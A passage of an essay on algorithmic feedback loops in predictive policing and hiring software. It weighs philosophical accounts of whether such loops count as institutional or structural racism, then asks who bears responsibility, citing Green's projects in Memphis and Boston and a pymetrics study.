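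These links are all between employers, so they stay within one domain, employment. A rejected applicant may later struggle to rent a flat or get a loan because she has less money, as she might after any other rejection. Shared hiring software could worsen the harm from these existing links between domains by increasing the racial disparity in hiring. It would create a new link only if a landlord or lender also used the applicant's game results, or if employers, landlords and lenders all relied on a common score.

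Like a shared belief, an applicant's stored game results follow her to every employer that uses the software, although the employers' models usually differ. If she expected all the models to give her low scores, she might stop applying, like the workers in Coate and Loury's model who don't learn a skill that employers won't reward. But game results don't shape how teachers, neighbours or police officers see a racial group, so their influence is much narrower than that of the beliefs Reskin describes.

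### Should such a loop be called racism?

Matthew borrows the philosopher Tommie Shelby's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic institutional racism. Intrinsic racism lies in an institution's aims, its rules or how it applies them. Extrinsic racism lies only in the effects of neutral policies on a group that is already unfairly disadvantaged. Matthew accepts that intrinsic racism exists, giving slavery and apartheid as examples, but argues that extrinsic racism isn't racism.

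His main objection is that harmful effects don't explain what makes an institution racist. If an asteroid destroyed the part of a town where a disadvantaged group lives, nobody would call the asteroid racist. Good policies can also have bad effects. Many American states stopped employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms, partly to help Black men find work. The measures seem to have widened the racial employment gap, apparently because some employers then used race to guess who had a record. Under a definition based on effects alone, these measures would be racist.

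Matthew also finds it insufficient to add that the disadvantage must come from past injustice. He imagines a girl whose unjustly poor primary school leaves her unprepared for a good secondary school. The secondary school teaches and marks her fairly, and she falls further behind. That school helps perpetuate an injustice, but it isn't clear that the school itself acts unjustly.

By this reasoning, the urn with equal crime rates isn't racist when luck alone sends more patrols to a Black district. A loop that began with biased arrests is harder to classify. Matthew draws on the philosopher J. L. A. Garcia, who defines racism as racially based ill will or disregard and holds that it can infect an institution's aims, methods or assumptions. If prejudiced officers made the original arrests and the department now treats those arrests as a fair measure of crime, their prejudice has arguably entered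 the department's assumptions, even if nobody who works there now shares it.

Matthew's account also allows us to condemn an organisation for what it does after an audit. He counts a neutral rule as intrinsic racism if someone chose it for its unequal effect. He adds that the same is arguably true if an organisation adopted the rule innocently but its response to the effect depends on which race suffers. Suppose a police department learns that its software keeps sending patrols to Black neighbourhoods, and the department does nothing, although it would have fixed the problem for white neighbourhoods. The department's conduct has become racist even though the formula hasn't changed. To prove this, an investigator would need evidence about the department's decisions, not just the software's outputs.

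For a structural account, Matthew quotes the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who holds that we should analyse racism primarily in terms of "unjust and interlocking social structures" rather than individuals' attitudes. In her example about gender, Larry and Lisa have equal jobs and no prejudices, but only Lisa can get paid leave when they have a child. Lisa takes the leave and later works flexible hours, while Larry's pay and his power in the relationship grow, a result that neither partner's attitudes explain.

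Matthew replies that the example excludes prejudice by design. If the employer offered leave to both parents and Larry believed that childcare was women's work, his attitude would explain much of the inequality. The example shows that a structure can produce inequality without prejudice, but not that most inequality arises this way. The urn model has the same limit because it assumes an honest officer. It proves that a patrol disparity can arise without prejudice, but it is no evidence that Oakland's police were unprejudiced.

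Matthew also argues that an explanation of an outcome should put its most direct causes first. If a biased manager rejects a Black applicant, the manager's act matters more than the background conditions. This principle is less helpful when software screens applicants first. The most direct cause is then a score rather than a biased act, and any prejudice may lie years back, in the choices that produced the employer's current staff.

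The political theorist Iris Marion Young, whom Matthew also quotes, sees social structure as the accumulated result of many people's actions, often without coordination. This describes a feedback loop in policing fairly well, because its results come from officers who record offences, residents who do or don't report crimes, analysts who choose the data, and a company that sells the software.

Bonilla-Silva's terms differ from all of these. He uses "racism" only for racial ideology and calls the wider set of unequal relations and practices a society's racial structure. In his account, the practices that now reproduce racial inequality in the United States are increasingly covert, are part of how institutions normally operate, avoid racial language and are invisible to most white people. Predictive policing can have all these features, so by his definitions a patrol formula can belong to a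 racial structure without being racist itself.

If structural racism means lasting racial disadvantage that institutions, rules and history produce together, a feedback loop can be part of it when segregated housing and decades of unequal arrests lead to new patrols, but not when the loop starts by chance in one police department.

### Who is answerable?

Matthew holds individuals responsible for discrimination even when an institution cancels its effects. A thief has still done wrong if the state fully compensates the victim. Similarly, if a police department corrected its data so that biased arrests no longer affected its patrols, the officers who made those arrests would still have wronged the people they arrested. His approach is less useful for a loop that nobody intended or knew about, since there may be no one to blame until someone discovers it.

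Haslanger's approach shifts attention from people with bad attitudes to structures, and so to whoever can change them. If Young is right that structures consist of many people's actions, those people would have to share responsibility for changing them, but each could then leave the work to the others.

A practical answer is to start with the organisation that deploys the system, because it usually chooses the records and the threshold, decides what staff do with the scores, and can stop using the system. Green's book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026), a manual for data scientists, indirectly supports this. Green doesn't excuse data scientists from responsibility, and wants them to judge an algorithm by its effects in practice instead of its mathematical properties. But those effects often depend on decisions that only the organisation can make.

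One of Green's own projects illustrates this. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Hendrix (2026) interviews Green about a tool his team built to help the city of Memphis decide which run-down properties to repair or demolish. The tool stopped working soon after the team handed it over because the city didn't have the staff to maintain it. The city also lacked the money to act on the tool's predictions, so better predictions would not have helped.

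*Pour un réalisme algorithmique* (Guillaud, 2026), a review of the book, describes a project in Boston that turned out better. Green was supposed to help ambulances respond faster, but he found that most call-outs were requests for social services, not medical emergencies. He and the emergency services proposed a separate team to handle these requests, which freed ambulances for urgent cases. A model that only moved ambulances around the city would have left the emergency services doing social work they weren't equipped for.

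Placing all the responsibility on the deploying organisation would still miss some harms. Each of the 156 employers in the pymetrics study could check its own jobs for racial gaps and change which employees served as examples of success. But only pymetrics, or a regulator with access to its data, could see that an applicant had also failed at the other companies where she had applied.
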